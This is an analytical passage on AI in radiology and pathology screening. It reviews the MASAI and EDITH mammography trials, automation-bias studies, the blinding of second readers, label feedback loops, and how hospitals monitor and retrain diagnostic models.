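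Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds. The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, compared with about 262 and 93 in the control group. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers but prevented at most about 11 from surfacing between rounds. Many of the others would presumably have been found at a later screen, and some might never have caused harm. Finding them early may still help the women concerned, but the higher sensitivity mostly reflects these extra cancers rather than the small reduction in interval cancers.

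The trial also cannot isolate the effect of triage. According to Lund University, the AI sorted the examinations and also marked suspicious findings on the mammograms for the radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review from 2026, treats triage and displayed marks as separate uses of AI, but MASAI used both for every woman in its AI group.

Replacing two readers with one cannot find more cancers unless it changes how carefully people read. The 76 extra cancers probably came from the marks, or from radiologists looking harder at examinations they knew to be high-risk. The single readers may have missed some cancers that a second reader would have caught, and the cancers found because of the marks would hide those misses in the total. A hospital that adopted only the triage would need fewer reads but might not find the extra cancers. To separate the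 effects, a trial would need one group with triage but no marks, and another with marks but two readers for everyone.

Some proposals go further than MASAI and have no radiologist read low-risk examinations. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which radiologists would have read only those the AI rated as high-risk. This would have cut human reading by an estimated 70% or so. A double-reading programme can cut at most half of its reads if a radiologist still sees every examination, so many women would have had no human reader. The policy would have missed 2.7% of the cancers the programme had found. Like the Dutch study, this was a retrospective calculation.

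### The UK trial

A British trial called EDITH will compare two of these policies with standard double reading. The record in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) plans for 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The trial randomises clinic days, so all the women screened at a centre on the same day are in the same group:

- In the control group, two human readers interpret every mammogram.
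- In the replacement group, one human reads the mammogram and the AI acts as the second reader.
- In the triage group, one human reads low-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones, with the AI's result available to them.

Disagreements about recall go to human arbitration. In the triage group, examinations with a very high AI score also go to arbitration, even if the readers see nothing wrong. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar safety net, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result and then also discuss the cases with the top risk score at their consensus meeting. This design saves no reads, but it means that top-scoring cases are discussed even when both radiologists read them as negative.

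The EDITH researchers will test whether screening in each AI group finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a target based on MASAI, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Across the more than two million women screened each year in the United Kingdom, those limits would mean about 2,000 more cancers found and 4,000 more recalls. The researchers will also record arbitration rates and reading workload, which matter because the AI's false alarms could use up much of the time saved.

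NHS England announced in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (November 2026) that Cambridge University Hospitals had started recruiting and that the other sites would open over the following months. Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), centres may begin with a short period in which two people read every mammogram as usual but can also consider the AI's result, so that staff can check the system and get used to it.

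EDITH is due to continue enrolment until November 2028. The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. The final analysis requires another screening round or more than three years of follow-up, so it cannot be complete before late 2031. The trial should show whether replacing a reader or triaging by risk works better in British practice. But readers in the triage group will know the AI's result, so this trial will not isolate the effect of triage either.

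### The policies compared

The table gives human reads per case under standard reading and then under each policy. The mammogram figures exclude arbitration, except those from the study by Sharma and colleagues.

| Study | What triggers another human read | Human reads per case | Errors caught or missed | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, mammograms | AI and reader disagree | 2.03 → 1.12, including arbitration | Cancers found per 1,000: 8.8 → 8.6 (UK), 7.7 → 7.6 (Hungary) | Retrospective simulation |
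| Baek and colleagues, retinal photographs | AI and reader disagree | 2.00–2.10 → 1.02–1.11, including arbitration | AI's false alarms corrected: 64–100%. AI's misses corrected: 0–54% | Retrospective reconstruction from independent reads |
| Chekmeyan and colleagues, urgent CT | AI positive, report negative, AI output unopened | 1 → 1.0004 | 26 missed diagnoses found in 46 reviews | Analysis of a quality-assurance workflow, no control group |
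| Verboom and colleagues, mammograms | AI uncertain (two human reads, otherwise none) | 2 → 1.24 | Cancers found per 1,000: 6.7 → 6.6 | Retrospective simulation |
| Gommers and colleagues (MASAI), mammograms | High AI risk score | 2 → about 1.1 | Interval cancers per 1,000: 1.76 → 1.55 | Randomised trial, with AI marks shown to readers |
| Norwegian study discussed by Yao and Chae, tomosynthesis | High AI risk score (otherwise no human read) | 2 → about 0.6 | 2.7% of screen-detected cancers missed | Retrospective simulation |

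The reads are not equivalent across rows, because reviewing a CT scan takes longer than reading a mammogram. The retrospective studies also take most of their known cancers from human double reading, so a policy can easily appear to miss cancers, while few of the extra cancers it might find are counted. Only MASAI randomised women and followed them to see which cancers were diagnosed later.

The main alternatives to a disagreement model are entropy and the risk score, since these are also available before anyone has read the image. Researchers could compare all three on past examinations that two radiologists read independently. They would rank the examinations by each score, assign second reads to the same share of top-ranked examinations each time, and count how many of the cancers that only one radiologist had marked were in that share. If the disagreement model did no better than the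 AI's existing score, it would not justify collecting its training labels.

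## What changes once cases are flagged: readers, missing labels and drift

Like the CoDoC study and most of the screening simulations, a comparison of scores on past examinations would still assume that radiologists decide as they did before cases were flagged. In practice, radiologists would see flags or missing AI labels, and some would receive only difficult cases. Their past decisions do not show how they behave when they know why they were sent an image.

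### Telling readers that the AI has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption on 198 online participants, who were not clinicians. The participants looked at photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and decided whether each contained an animal. All 80 photographs were ones on which an AI would defer to a human, and the researchers balanced them so that the AI was right on half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages:

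| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | About 59% |

(The paper reports the first two figures, and its averages imply the others.)

Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants who knew the AI had deferred expected a hard photograph and concentrated more. Showing participants the AI's prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs the AI got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it got right. Participants already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, so seeing its correct predictions helped them less.

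In a medical experiment, a deferral message had a less welcome effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After three cases without AI, the researchers randomised them to two versions of an AI for six more. One version showed every prediction. The other replaced the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". On the conditions for which the software would hide the prediction, the results were:

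| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden, with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

A simulation would have used 62% as the accuracy after a deferral. The fall to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although each had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians new to clinical decision software and by 2 among those who had used it, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness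 could also explain part of the rise.

These were treatment decisions, but a radiologist could misread a gap on the screen in the same way. In Sanchez and colleagues' design, the radiologist must answer yes or no under Review Required. That may not prevent misses, because Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians also had to rate the likelihood of every condition, including those with hidden predictions.

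*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports better results from a study presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The study's software sorts an AI's mammogram predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the sorted predictions, although the article's summary gives the last figure as 93%. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly.

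This is an unpublished conference abstract, and its case mix was far from that of ordinary screening. Without AI, only 66.4% of the radiologists' negative results were correct. Given their sensitivity of 61.7%, this implies that roughly half of the cases involved cancer if specificity was about 75%. A rise in sensitivity this large would normally raise the AUC if specificity held steady, so the study may have been too small to measure the other changes. It also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the uncertain zone, because the software also showed radiologists which predictions to trust.

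### Pathologists and wrong predictions

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, in random order and with four weeks between the two sessions. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 (77.5%).

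The AI misled the pathologist in only some of the 93. In 12 of them, the pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it. In the other 81, the same pathologist also got the case wrong without AI. The 120 readings are all those with a wrong prediction, but they probably come from only 15 cases, since all eight pathologists read every case.

Even so, 12 is a large share of the readings in which the AI could have turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one. Despite the AI's wrong prediction, the pathologists made the correct diagnosis in 26 readings, and they made a different mistake in one. So at most 39 of the 120 readings (12 + 26 + 1) could have been right without AI, and in at least 31% of those the pathologist gave the AI's wrong answer when shown it. Some of these changes may be the pathologists' ordinary inconsistency.

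A policy of sending disagreements to another pathologist would have missed all 93 readings. Hiding the prediction would have exposed the 12, but probably few of the other 81, because most of the tasks were a choice between two answers. The pathologists also agreed with one another more when they used AI (a kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.55 without it). A department that requests second reads when its pathologists disagree would therefore request fewer, including on cases where the AI had led them to the same mistake.

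### When the AI reads first

The second readers in the mammography study by Sossavi and colleagues corrected the AI more readily. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8%, than when a radiologist did, at 85.0%. The paper's abstract presents these figures as the first readers' own accuracy, but the results section makes clear that they include the second reader's decision. The first readers alone performed as follows:

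| | AI alone | AI, then second reader | Radiologist alone | Radiologist, then second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

Final accuracy was lower after the AI because the AI was the weaker first reader. The researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which led it to raise far more false alarms than they did. The second readers narrowed the accuracy gap from 10.5 points to 4.2. They mainly removed false alarms when they followed the AI and found more cancers when they followed a radiologist. The comparison is approximate because the figures for radiologists alone average five people who each read all the mammograms, while each second reader saw only one first reader's marks per woman.

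To isolate the second readers' behaviour, the researchers adjusted for whether the first read was correct. The odds of a correct final decision were then about twice as high when the AI had read first. The radiologists may have been more sceptical of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot. They corrected 63% of its false alarms about coarse benign calcifications, for instance, but only 21% of those about benign masses.

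The researchers also randomised whether second readers knew who had read first. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew it was the AI, and in 13.6% when they did not. (These percentages fit 84 and 60 of 440 readings, so they are apparently shares of all AI-first readings, not of the AI's errors.) Easier mistakes cannot explain this difference, so scepticism probably contributed. But second readers also dismissed 13 correct cancer findings, all from the AI. Knowing the source made little difference here, with seven dismissals when they knew and six when they did not.

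### Whether second readers should be blind

Every second reader in that study saw the first reader's marks, so the study cannot show whether hiding them would have been better. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compared second reads with and without access to the first reader's decision among 1,119,191 women in England. At a woman's first screen, if the first reader had recommended recall, second readers did the same 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they could not. If the first reader had not recommended recall, second readers recommended it about 2.3% of the time either way. Seeing the first reader's decision therefore appears to have swayed second readers only when that decision was to recall.

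Blinding also changes how much disagreement a programme observes. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded and 33.0% if not. A model trained to predict disagreement between readers under one arrangement would be miscalibrated under the other.

After arbitration, the programme recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the second reader was not. It found cancer in 0.88% and 0.86% of women, respectively. The women were not randomised, and first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, which blinding cannot have caused. But recalls were also lower with blinding at the six centres that used both arrangements.

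In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, second readers who could not see the first reader's decision recalled another 612 women among 99,013 examinations and found 82 more cancers, or one for every seven or eight extra recalls. But European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, and British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves.

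Blinding is the better default for selective second reads because the hospital wants an independent opinion and may later use the answer as a training label. An arbitrator can then see both opinions and know which came from the AI. A blind second reader may still guess that a case was chosen because it was contentious. The department can make that guess less reliable by mixing in randomly chosen cases that the model did not flag.

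### The label loop

Flagging also affects the data that a hospital collects for its next disagreement model. When software enters a finding in the report automatically, the radiologist may barely look at it. If they leave it in, the hospital records this as agreement. A model trained on those records will learn that such findings are safe to enter automatically. No study appears to have measured this feedback loop in a hospital, so the numbers in this example are invented.

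Suppose the software automatically enters any finding with a predicted chance of disagreement below 20%. When radiologists look carefully at faint shadows that the AI labelled as pneumonia, they reject 24% of the labels. The disagreement model predicts 18%, so the software enters these findings. Radiologists then look less carefully and remove only half of the labels they would otherwise have rejected.

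| Per 1,000 of these findings | Radiologist checks each one | Entered automatically | Entered automatically, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a careful radiologist would reject | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Labels the radiologist rejects | 240 | 120 | 80 |
| Unwanted labels left in reports | 0 | 120 | 160 |
| Recorded disagreement | 24% | 12% | 8% |

The retrained model predicts 12%, so the findings stay well below the threshold. If radiologists then grow more trusting and remove only a third of the labels they would reject on a careful look, as in the last column, the next model would predict 8%. Each model would seem well calibrated because the hospital would check the model's predictions against the same faulty records.

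The hospital can correct this by selecting one in ten of the automatically entered findings at random and asking another radiologist to read the image without seeing the AI's label or the report. In 100 such reads, about 24 would differ from the AI. The 95% confidence interval would be about 16–32%, which is enough to show that the recorded 12% is too low. To tell whether the true rate is above the 20% threshold, the hospital would need at least 400 reads, which would narrow the interval to about 20–28%.

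When retraining the AI, the hospital should replace the unchecked labels with these blind reads and count each read ten times, since it stands for ten findings. It should also audit findings that the AI marked as absent and the software did not display, because readers may not have looked for those either. The same reads can help measure errors that the AI and the reader share.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends that random audits include AI-generated labels and that developers record where each label came from. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) also calls for tracking the origin of data, because AI-written medical records can end up in the training data of later models. A reporting system could do this by recording whether a radiologist confirmed a finding or just left it in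 place.

A hospital that monitors its AI by comparing its predictions with radiology reports could miss the loop. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from the reports and compares them with the AI's predictions. If the reporting software has already copied the AI's finding into the report, the report and the prediction will match whether or not anyone checked the finding.

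Errors shared by the AI and the reference labels can also exaggerate the benefit of AI assistance. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on labels from the same public collection. The students' accuracy rose with AI assistance from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against that collection's labels. It rose from 78.4% to 80.8% when scored against the labels of a separate panel of radiologists, which was not a significant improvement. The panel's labels were also uncertain, since it left out 23 images as indeterminate and its members often disagreed before they discussed the cases.

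### Drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time. A disagreement model can drift even if nobody alters it, because the disagreement rate also depends on the diagnostic AI, the images and the readers. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* lists new scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as causes of drift in imaging AI, and *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* adds changes in diagnostic criteria and reporting standards. The remedy depends on the cause:

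| What changed | Effect on disagreement | How to get new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the diagnostic AI | The AI labels the same images differently | Run the new version on stored images and compare it with existing blind reads |
| Scanner or imaging protocol | Both models receive images unlike their training data | Collect blind reads of the new images |
| Patients | Some findings become more or less common | Collect blind reads of recent cases |
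| Readers, or their habits | Readers respond differently to the same AI label | Collect reads from the current team |

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) shows why a new team may respond differently. Among the 227 radiologists in Moehring and colleagues' chest X-ray dataset, average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more, as did those whose confidence better matched their accuracy. These differences were small, at about 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points per standard deviation. The falling rejection rate in the pulmonary embolism study suggests that a team's habits can change much more as it gets used to an AI.

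### What to monitor and when to retrain

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets limits on normal variation. Suppose readers usually disagree with 5% of 1,000 independent predictions a week. With limits of three standard deviations, the normal range would be about 2.9% to 7.1%, and the hospital would investigate any week outside it. Predictions about several findings on one X-ray are not independent, so a hospital should base its limits on how much the rate has varied in past weeks.

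The overall disagreement rate can stay at 5% while the AI's false alarms fall and its misses rise, so the hospital should count each type of disagreement separately. It should also compare the disagreement rate in routine reads with the rate in blind reads. If only the routine rate falls, radiologists are probably checking the AI less. If both fall, the AI may have improved, or the cases may have become easier.

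The number of flags per day shows whether the department can keep up with second reads, and the share of second reads that change a result shows whether they are still worthwhile. The hospital should also check the disagreement model's calibration against blind reads. Averages can hide problems in one group of patients or on one scanner. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that tracks performance and calibration by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and imaging protocol.

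Small audits detect only large changes. At a disagreement rate of 5%, 1,000 random blind reads contain about 50 disagreements. If the model flags 40 of them, its true positive rate is 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. A hospital that needs a more precise figure can pool several months of audits or sample high-scoring cases more often.

If the model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are too high or too low, recalibration is enough. If its AUC on blind reads has fallen below a limit the hospital set in advance, the model needs retraining. When the diagnostic AI gets a new version, the hospital should run a check before radiologists see its output. The hospital should always keep some blind reads out of training to test the updated model.

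The PACS-AI platform also uses update criteria fixed in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration requests in its guidance on planned changes to AI devices. If performance breaches a limit, the hospital retests the model in silent mode, in which clinicians do not see its output, and returns to an earlier version if the problem persists. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends agreeing on "stop rules" for when to switch a model off and putting someone in charge of monitoring.

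According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, many hospitals often rely on informal feedback, retrospective audits and reports of harm. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into practice, and note that few others have published practical experience. No retraining schedule for a disagreement model appears to have been tested, so a hospital would have to set its first limits from its own blind reads.
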